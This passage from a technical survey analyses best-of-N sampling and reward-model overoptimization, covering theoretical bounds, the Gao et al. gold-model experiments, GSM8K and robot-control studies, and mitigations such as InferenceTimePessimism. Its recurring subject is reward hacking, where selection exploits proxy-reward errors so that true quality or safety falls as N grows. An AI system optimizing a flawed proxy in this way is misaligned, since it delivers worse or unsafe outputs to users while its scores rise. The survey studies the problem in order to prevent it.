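up to a constant. E_M is the total amount by which the probabilities under π* exceed M times those under the generator. For the policy that uses the best 4% of answers, it is zero once M reaches 25. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every selection method, and best-of-N with the right N matches it up to a logarithmic factor. By this measure, a more complicated method can't offer a substantially better guarantee.

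The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because win rate ignores the size of an improvement, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. The effect is extreme when the best answer is rare. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 0.01. A policy that always finds the rare answer gets a hundred times the reward of one that always returns the best of the rest. But the second policy beats a fresh sample 99.9% of the time, almost as often as the first. Huang and colleagues' hard cases rely on rare answers that greatly affect expected reward but, as Sriraman and Block point out, barely affect win rate.

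The two results also use different measures of error, and neither measure bounds the other. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or best-of-N's choice. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order, which gives a large pairwise error but a negligible squared error. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a high expected reward, but they accept that the two results don't formally contradict each other.

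Both papers agree on several points:

- Best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large, since both bounds contain a term that grows with N.
- For binary rewards, where an answer is simply right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. A policy's win rate is then ½ plus half its gain in accuracy over the generator, so the two measures of success coincide.
- Best-of-N needs a suitable N, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the right value for a particular prompt.

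"Optimal" here means that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, but that guarantee may be useless. The reward model in the first example misorders 25% of pairs. At that error rate, ignoring the unknown constant, the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound is 1.4 at N = 4, although a loss in win rate can't exceed 1. With 1% of pairs misordered, the term is still 0.74 at N = 16. The bound must cover the case where every error falls on the top-ranked answers, but in the first example the errors were spread evenly and best-of-N did well.

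For a chatbot that people judge by comparing answers, win rate is probably the better measure. It is a poor measure when some failures are much worse than others, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. There is also a practical argument for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block observe that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the regularized method in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

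The guarantee also depends on the opponent. Many evaluations compare a model with a strong outside model rather than with its own generator. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to the generator's. If the opponent often gives answers that the generator almost never produces, L is very large and the guarantee is lost.

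### When true quality turns

Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem about how quality changes with N for a particular reward model, which worst-case bounds don't describe. They rank answers from 0 to 1 by proxy reward and consider methods with one setting, such as N, that controls how strongly the method favours high-ranked answers.

The theorem requires two things of the method. First, raising the setting must shift probability towards higher ranks, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with rank. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting must be continuous and increasing in rank. Best-of-N meets both conditions. Its density at rank u is N·u^(N−1), so going from N = 4 to N = 16 multiplies the density by 4u¹², and the derivative of the log-density with respect to N is 1/N + log u.

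Khalaf and colleagues conclude that expected true reward then has at most one turning point. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking.

Best-of-N stops improving quality when, among the answers it currently returns, a higher rank under the reward model no longer goes with higher quality. Let r* be an answer's true reward and u its rank under the reward model, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The slope of expected true reward with respect to N is the average of r*·(1/N + log u) over the returned answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, so the slope equals the covariance between r* and log u.

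A reward model might work well except on the answers it scores highest. In this example, answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of its scores are good, and all others are bad, including the top 0.1%. Best-of-N returns a good answer with probability 0.999^N − 0.9^N. That is 10% for a single sample, 95% near N = 45, 37% at N = 1,000 and under 1% at N = 5,000. If the reward model were tested on random pairs, only about one pair in 500 would include a misjudged top answer, so its accuracy would barely reveal the problem.

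The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. If the top 0.001% of answers in the example are good again, best-of-N succeeds 95% of the time at N = 50, 6% at N = 5,000 and almost always at N = 1,000,000. This case satisfies all the stated conditions, but its success rate has two turning points as N grows. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if true reward has at most one turning point when plotted against proxy rank.

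Many reward models may meet that extra condition, but a developer can't assume that theirs does. A drop in quality between N = 64 and N = 256 makes further decline likely but not certain. Steady improvement up to N = 256 doesn't rule out a decline at larger N.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) explains the different cases for tasks where each answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-N returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

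Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds with probability p² + 2p(1−p)q, so it beats a single sample exactly when q is above ½. For large N, typical scores stop mattering, and the result depends on whether correct or wrong answers more often receive extremely high scores.

| Does a correct answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which answers dominate the highest scores? | Accuracy as N grows |
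|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

Yano and colleagues work this out in detail for normally distributed scores. Let correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n), so the standard deviation matters more as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and later gets worse. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

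n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, the crossover is near n = 7 when σ_w = 1.5 and near n = 3,000 when σ_w = 1.25. A modest error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change the predicted crossover by a factor of hundreds. The formula also leaves out the share of correct answers, and it gives the point where the two maxima meet, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks.

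The model also explains why best-of-N often improves more slowly than pass@k. The chance that the pool contains no correct answer shrinks exponentially with N, but if scores are normally distributed, the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks much more slowly. The rate is roughly polynomial when the scores of correct answers have the larger variance.

Heavy tails can also help in this account. If the scores of correct answers have the heavier tail, extremely high scores become more reliable, and best-of-N can keep improving. In the earlier example, heavy tails were harmful because the extreme scores came from errors unrelated to quality.

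Yano and colleagues first checked the theory on synthetic normal scores, with p from 0.05 to 0.5. They found all four patterns where the theory predicted them, and the predicted crossover agreed well with the observed peak. This confirms the mathematics, but the test used the same distribution the theory assumes.

They then used an existing dataset of real answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. They scored these answers with six reward models chosen from the top of RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times for each N. Pass@k rose quickly, while best-of-N often rose more slowly, levelled off or declined. Correct answers scored higher on average in every setting they report, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. The main exception to the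 variance result was Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version, one of the six reward models.

The theory links that combination to reward hacking, but variance is an indirect measure of the upper tail of the scores. Wrong answers range from near misses to nonsense, and nonsense with very low scores would increase the variance among wrong answers without making any of them more likely to be selected. The declining accuracy curves are stronger evidence because they show that wrong answers are selected more often as the pool grows.

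### The ceiling set by a fallible verifier

Some selectors only accept or reject. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers at rate T and wrong ones at rate F, and a program returns a random accepted answer. A new sample is correct and accepted with probability pT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)F. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

pT / (pT + (1−p)F)

This expression doesn't depend on N, because extra samples add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. They only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the success rate as this expression multiplied by 1 − (1−s)^N, where s = pT + (1−p)F is the chance of accepting one sample. The proof assumes that samples for the same task are independent, and a task with no accepted answer counts as a failure.

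With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the results are:

| p | Success at N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36% | 76% | 86% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 27% | 48% | 50% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 3% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

The same verifier is much less useful on harder problems or, other things equal, with a weaker generator. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is 9 here, whatever the starting odds. At p = 0.1 the odds start at 1 to 9, so an accepted answer has only an even chance of being correct.

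Reducing false acceptances usually raises the ceiling on accuracy more than accepting more correct answers does. If 10% of the model's answers are correct (p = 0.1), and the reward model accepts 90% of correct answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (F = 0.1), the ceiling is 50%. Raising T to 1 lifts it to 53%, while lowering F to 0.01 lifts it to 91%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so putting an average p into it can be badly misleading. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time on half the tasks and never right on the other half. Its average p is 0.4, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 86%, but its actual ceiling is 97% on the first half and 0 on the second, or 49% overall. The accuracy of real generators is also uneven to some degree. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average, but almost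 never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

F also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared the basic tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with a more thorough version. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to be nearly right, so they can pass a weak test. A developer therefore needs to measure F again after changing the generator.

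LLM judges can have much higher error rates. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a judge chosen at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. At p = 0.4, those rates would limit accuracy to 55%.

A majority vote among several judgments raises the ceiling only if it raises the ratio T/F. On MATH-500, using nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly produced the same errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors were less consistent, and nine judgments raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

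As N grows, the success rate from choosing the highest-scoring answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, instead of the share among all accepted answers. Yano and colleagues' theory mostly predicts that this share will be 0 or 1, because it treats scores as continuous and either correct or incorrect answers eventually dominate at the highest scores. Values in between are common if many answers tie for the top score, as happens when many programs pass every test.

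The highest-scoring answers can be either more or less reliable than accepted answers in general. Iyengar tested a score from Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the top-scoring answer succeeded 86–93% of the time for N from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, it succeeded about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

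### When nobody can learn the reward

All these results take the reward model as given, but in practice it is learned from examples. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026), Hanneke, Wang and Xu study when examples are enough to pick good answers. They consider binary rewards and assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of possible rewards. For each training prompt, the learner sees k answers from the generator and is told which are good. For a new prompt, it must pick a good answer from k fresh samples.

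If every sample has at least some fixed chance of being good, a large enough pool almost certainly contains a good answer. The harder question is whether any finite number of training examples can teach the learner to recognize it.

The answer depends on a quantity called the alignment dimension of the class of rewards. Given d cases, each with a prompt and two answers, there are 2^d ways to mark one answer in each case as good and the other as bad. If the class contains a matching reward for every one of these markings, knowing the right choice in some cases reveals nothing about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of cases exists, and it is infinite if there is no largest d.

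Suppose an answer is good if it is shorter than some unknown limit. This class has dimension 0, and the learner needs no data, because if any candidate is good, the shortest one is. If good answers could be either those shorter than some limit or those longer than it, the dimension is 1, and the learner needs examples to find out which. If any combination of good and bad answers is possible on each of infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite, and examples from old prompts don't help with new ones.

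Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that successful selection is learnable if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. When it is infinite, every way of learning to select must fail, including learning a reward first and optimizing it later, so this result is not evidence that separating the two steps causes the failure. When the dimension is finite, their method learns which of two answers to prefer and then runs a tournament among the candidates, without having to score each answer.

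The theorem doesn't apply to graded rewards such as helpfulness. It also doesn't apply when the true reward lies outside the assumed class, as it usually does when a neural network approximates human judgment. The training data must include several labelled answers per prompt. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave open what can be learned from ordinary demonstrations, which contain only one good answer per prompt.

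## Experiments that track true quality as the number of candidates grows

In theory, true quality can keep rising with N, level off or fall, depending on where the reward model makes its mistakes. To find out which happens, researchers score the selected answers at increasing values of N with both the proxy reward and a better measure of quality. Human ratings would be the natural choice for the better measure, but fitting a curve would take a great many of them, because the curve needs many points and each point needs many ratings to detect the small change in quality from one N to the next.

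### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where OpenAI had trained it to predict human preferences. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
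2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the comparisons. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
4. They optimized against each proxy, with best-of-N or with PPO, and recorded the proxy score and the gold score of the results.

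The gold score is the true reward by definition here, so a program can compute it for as many answers as the experiment needs.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. They shifted the scores so that the generator's average was 0. These formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R = d · (α − β·d)

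Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down later. Each method has its own α and β, and these values can change with the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt it holds for very small divergences.

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. N grows exponentially with the divergence, so the gain declines slowly as N increases. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about N = 150, the formula gives 95% of the peak gain at N = 1,000 and 66% at N = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

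Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

As shown in the previous section, independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model's scores would make true quality improve more slowly but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

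### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

True quality suffered less when the proxy reward model was larger. β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, so the differences between sizes came from β alone.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training for one pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

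Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger generator therefore did not appear to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner, although one might expect a more capable model to. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

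The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, since RLHF normally relies on it to prevent reward hacking. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalties and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the model stop moving earlier, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, but they warn that their finding about it may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

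### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both for true quality to peak and for it to decline afterwards. Each PPO update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With best-of-N, it grows only as log N. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

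The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it then reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. Best-of-N was more efficient per nat, but a developer who could stop each method at its best point would have got better answers from training in this setup.

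Gao and colleagues also use their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. Splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

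### What the 2026 re-examination adds

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start with an idealized model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

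σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This limit applies to every way of using the comparisons. For best-of-16, K is 1.84 nats, so the gain can't exceed 1.92σ. That is close to the 1.77σ that a perfect reward model achieves in the earlier example with normally distributed quality.

The second term in the minimum is new. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best. If p is one in a thousand, the limit stops rising near N = 1,600 with 300,000 comparisons, and near N = 5 with 600. Nobody knows p for a real model, so these figures only illustrate how the useful N depends on the amount of data. The theorem shows that the limit levels off, but it doesn't predict how far true quality will fall after its peak with a particular reward model.

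Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama supplied the preferences, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and used the same answers for every proxy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

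With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b·√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The peak therefore rises very slowly with more data, since √(log M) grows by only 40% as M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well as the square root for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range, so they are hard to distinguish in this experiment. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

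Each prompt in the training data contributed 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand. Some of the improvement probably came from the greater variety of prompts, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The same rule fitted a version of the experiment meant to represent reinforcement learning, in which Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 stored answers to approximate the tilted distribution. Reweighting doesn't change the model's weights or produce answers outside the pool, and it can't move the distribution more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the generator. The re-examination therefore extends the 2022 results on best-of-N more than those on training. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

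### Grade-school mathematics with a weak reward model

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems with numerical answers. A program can check each final answer against the known solution, so measuring true quality doesn't require a second reward model.

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per problem with several language models and selected among them with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. As N grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, while their accuracy rose at first and then fell. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator, accuracy at N = 8,192 was 5.6% (± 1.1 points) below that of a single answer sampled without selection.

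A rising score doesn't rule this out, because adding a candidate to a pool can raise the highest score but can't lower it. The average winning score therefore goes up with N however bad the reward model is.

Huang and colleagues also tested three larger reward models on the same problems and generator. At N = 8,192, these raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, repeated the test with three other generators. They stored 512 answers to each of the 1,319 test problems and set N to powers of two up to 256. They also tried a newer reward model from Skywork, which has 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than OASST. The table gives the change in accuracy from a single sample to best-of-256, in percentage points.

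| Generator | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the peak came at a different N for each generator:

- For Qwen, the best N was 1, so any selection did harm. Accuracy was already about 0.3 points lower at around N = 4.
- For Llama, the peak was somewhere between N = 2 and N = 128. Accuracy there was at least 0.3 points above a single sample, and it then fell by at least 0.8 points by N = 256.
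- For Gemma, the peak was also between N = 2 and N = 128. Accuracy there was at least 4.8 points above a single sample, and it fell by at least 0.6 points by N = 256, which still left most of the gain.

These falls are small. Llama solves about 7 fewer of the 1,319 problems than it does with a single sample, and Qwen about 20 fewer. A different set of problems might well reverse the result for Llama. The difference between the two reward models is much larger, and it appears with all three generators. OASST and Skywork are similar in size, so the number of parameters can't be the main reason for it.

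### Robots that choose among actions

In a study of reward hacking in robot control, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The 60 simulated tasks require the robot to handle objects while respecting safety constraints, such as not touching a simulated human hand.

The model proposes N short sequences of actions. A verifier simulates five control steps of each one and scores it, weighting safety and progress towards the goal equally. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the process repeats. An episode can last 200 control steps, so there may be 40 selections in a row, each affecting the robot's situation at the next.

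The researchers introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulation. One was random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. The robot moved in the accurate simulation, so the errors affected only which actions the verifier chose. For comparison, a perfect verifier scored actions with the accurate simulation.

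The clearest decline was in a group of five difficult human-safety tasks with an arm that responded too strongly. Between N = 30 and N = 75, the share of episodes the robot completed safely fell from 77% to 64%, and the share with a safety violation rose from 13% to 20%. With the perfect verifier, safe completion stayed above 80%. These figures come from a repeat with 18 runs per task. The original 10 runs showed a similar fall in safe completion, from 82% to 70%.

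This case has two weaknesses. Khattar and colleagues chose the group after seeing the results, and a search through many groups is likely to find some that decline by chance. The verifier's score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so proxy reward didn't simply rise while true quality fell. The highest score in a single pool can't fall as candidates are added, but this average covers the situations the robot got into, which differ from one N to another.

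Results on a group of easier obstacle-avoidance tasks, with noise in the object positions, fit the definition of reward hacking better. As the number of candidates N increased from 30 to 75, the average predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the reward of the same actions in the accurate simulation fell slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

Other tasks showed no steady decline:

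- In the difficult human-safety tasks, noise in the object positions gave 56% safe completion at N = 5, 48% at N = 30 and 56% again at N = 75.
- In a group that combined obstacles with human hands, safe completion rose from 8% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 75.
- In a task of placing a frying pan, the predicted reward rose with N, but the robot almost never succeeded at any N. With the perfect verifier it reached 100%. Selection had no early gain to lose here.

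Across all 60 tasks and three errors, extra candidates helped a little. Safe completion rose from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% at N = 75, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the perfect verifier, safe completion was 49.8% and violations were 4.5%. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

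Khattar and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions that the verifier had wrongly predicted to be safe. They took recorded decisions with 75 candidates each and noise in the object positions, and applied a rule that rejects every action with a predicted violation. The rule picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when choosing among the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when choosing among all 75. Some of this increase may be because more decisions were counted with 75 candidates, where the rule always chose something. With 5, the researchers left out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe and the rule chose nothing. But unsafe choices also roughly tripled between 5 and 75 candidates for each of the other two errors, where the number of decisions counted hardly changed.

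### What a gold reward can show about human judgement

The gold-model experiments show what happens when a network is trained to imitate a judge from a limited number of examples and then used to select answers in the judge's place. Something similar should happen when the judges are people. The GSM8K results also rise and then fall, so the pattern doesn't depend on measuring quality with a second reward model. But the exact values of α and β, and the N at which quality peaks, probably don't apply to human judges.

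The synthetic setup is probably too optimistic in one respect, because a proxy may match another reward model more easily than it would match people's judgments. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be correlated with each other. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, for example, selecting long answers raises both scores even if the answers are no better. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families, but two language models may still share mistakes that people wouldn't make.

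One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how a gold score can depart from human judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the proxy selected the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. At N = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer.

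People also sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and no gold model trained on human choices can reveal this. Gao and colleagues call it a separate source of overoptimization and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work. It would make true quality start to decline earlier, or fall further, than the gold score indicates. None of the experiments in this section asked people to rate the selected answers as N grew, so the size of this effect is unknown.

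### How common the fall is at ordinary values of N

Each candidate requires a full generation, so a service that answers users directly is more likely to draw tens of candidates than thousands. Many of the dramatic results come from much larger pools.

Even there, selection usually did better than a single sample. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini on three sets of problems with four reward models each, at N = 8,192. Average accuracy was higher than for a single sample in ten of the twelve combinations. The other two both used OASST, and in one of them the loss only just exceeded the margin of error. In Schweisthal and colleagues' experiments, four of the six combinations improved at N = 256, and the two that didn't also used OASST. In the robot study, average safe completion at N = 75 was above the starting level for all three errors.

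A decline from the peak is more common than a decline below the starting point, as the results for Gemma show. The decline from the peak also does less harm, since it mainly wastes computation on candidates that make the answer slightly worse. A developer who compares only N = 1 with the largest N won't notice it.

These counts don't give a general rate, because researchers who study reward hacking tend to choose settings where it occurs. The counts do suggest that the reward model's quality relative to the generator matters more than N. Qwen lost accuracy with OASST from the first few extra candidates, while with Skywork it was still ahead at N = 256. Even a small N can therefore reduce accuracy when the reward model scores the generator's answers inaccurately.

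## Tests of methods that make selection more reliable

The most direct way to fix a faulty reward model is to replace it with a better one. A developer who can't replace it can still change how a program uses its scores. Some methods limit the influence of extreme scores, while others choose N more carefully, add a second score or allow the program to return nothing.

### Limiting how far a high score can carry an answer

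Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before, so N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the optimization. InferenceTimePessimism, the regularized method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two with a second setting, β:

1. The generator produces N answers and the reward model scores them.
2. The program finds a cutoff λ such that the weights (r − λ)/β, with negative values replaced by 0, average exactly 1 over the N answers.
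3. It goes through the answers in order and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts. In the experiments, if it accepted none, it returned the best-of-N answer.

The table shows how the weight divides among the four answers about the South African president from the first section.

| Candidate | Proxy reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
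|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 34% | 22.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 62% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

InferenceTimePessimism's weight on an answer rises linearly with its score, whereas the weight in the RLHF optimum rises exponentially. The linear weight limits how much an extreme score can raise an answer's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely, whatever N is. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. InferenceTimePessimism returns such an answer at most about 0.01% of the time. Best-of-8,192 returns one about 8% of the time, because that is how often its pool contains one.

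InferenceTimePessimism's linear weighting also requires fewer samples than exponential weighting. At β = 0.1, it needs on the order of ten samples, times a logarithmic factor, while approximating the exponential version with the same accept-or-reject procedure would take on the order of e^10, or about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, their method's regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound for every selection method, and that raising N further doesn't weaken this guarantee. Quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The right β depends on the reward model's error and the coverage coefficient. Developers rarely know either, so they have to tune β instead of N.

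### Whether pessimism beats a well-chosen N

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, on harder problems from MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They compared InferenceTimePessimism at its best β with best-of-8,192. These are the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, as changes relative to the accuracy of a single sample:

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
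|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-based (2 billion) | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-based (3 billion) | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53.2% | +63.7% |

The margins of error are about 2 points, so pessimism clearly helped with OASST and clearly hurt with ArmoRM. Across four generators and three sets of problems, InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons and best-of-8,192 in 15, with one tie. The result again varies with the reward model, with pessimism ahead in 20 of the 22 comparisons that use the two smaller reward models but only 8 of the 22 that use the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

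Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses. On one GSM8K problem they examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a large N was safe and any restraint in following the scores discarded useful information.

The comparison is also uneven, because β is tuned but N is fixed at a value where reward hacking is severe. The tables contain no results for tuned N, so they can't confirm the claim in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that tuned best-of-N mostly did better. But tuning N can only raise best-of-N's average, so tuned best-of-N would win at least the 15 comparisons that best-of-8,192 won. For the other comparisons, Huang and colleagues write in an appendix that properly tuned best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism perform similarly.

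The evidence therefore supports "about as well" more than "better". Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so the later conclusion is not an independent check, although it counts against his own earlier method.

The theory also predicts a draw in these tests, because every answer is either right or wrong, and a well-tuned best-of-N is already optimal for binary rewards. The method should have an advantage when rewards vary in size. Huang and colleagues tried it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares open-ended answers, but they used only 128 prompts and 5 repetitions, and the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

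InferenceTimePessimism is still useful to a developer who can't find the right N. Over a range of β values, it lost less accuracy at large N than best-of-N did, although avoiding the loss completely usually required tuning β.

### Choosing at random among the top answers

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to keep optimization from getting stronger as N grows. Their method draws N answers, ranks them by score, keeps the top N/M (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With N = 64 and M = 16, for example, it picks at random among the four highest-scoring answers. If M is at least N, the method is the same as best-of-N.

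As N grows, this approaches sampling from the top 1/M of everything the generator would produce. No answer becomes more than about M times as likely, and the loss in win rate is at most a constant times

E_M(π*‖π_ref) + M · ε_pw + 1/N

where the first two terms have the same meaning as in the bound for best-of-N. The error term contains M instead of N, so extra samples no longer make it larger.

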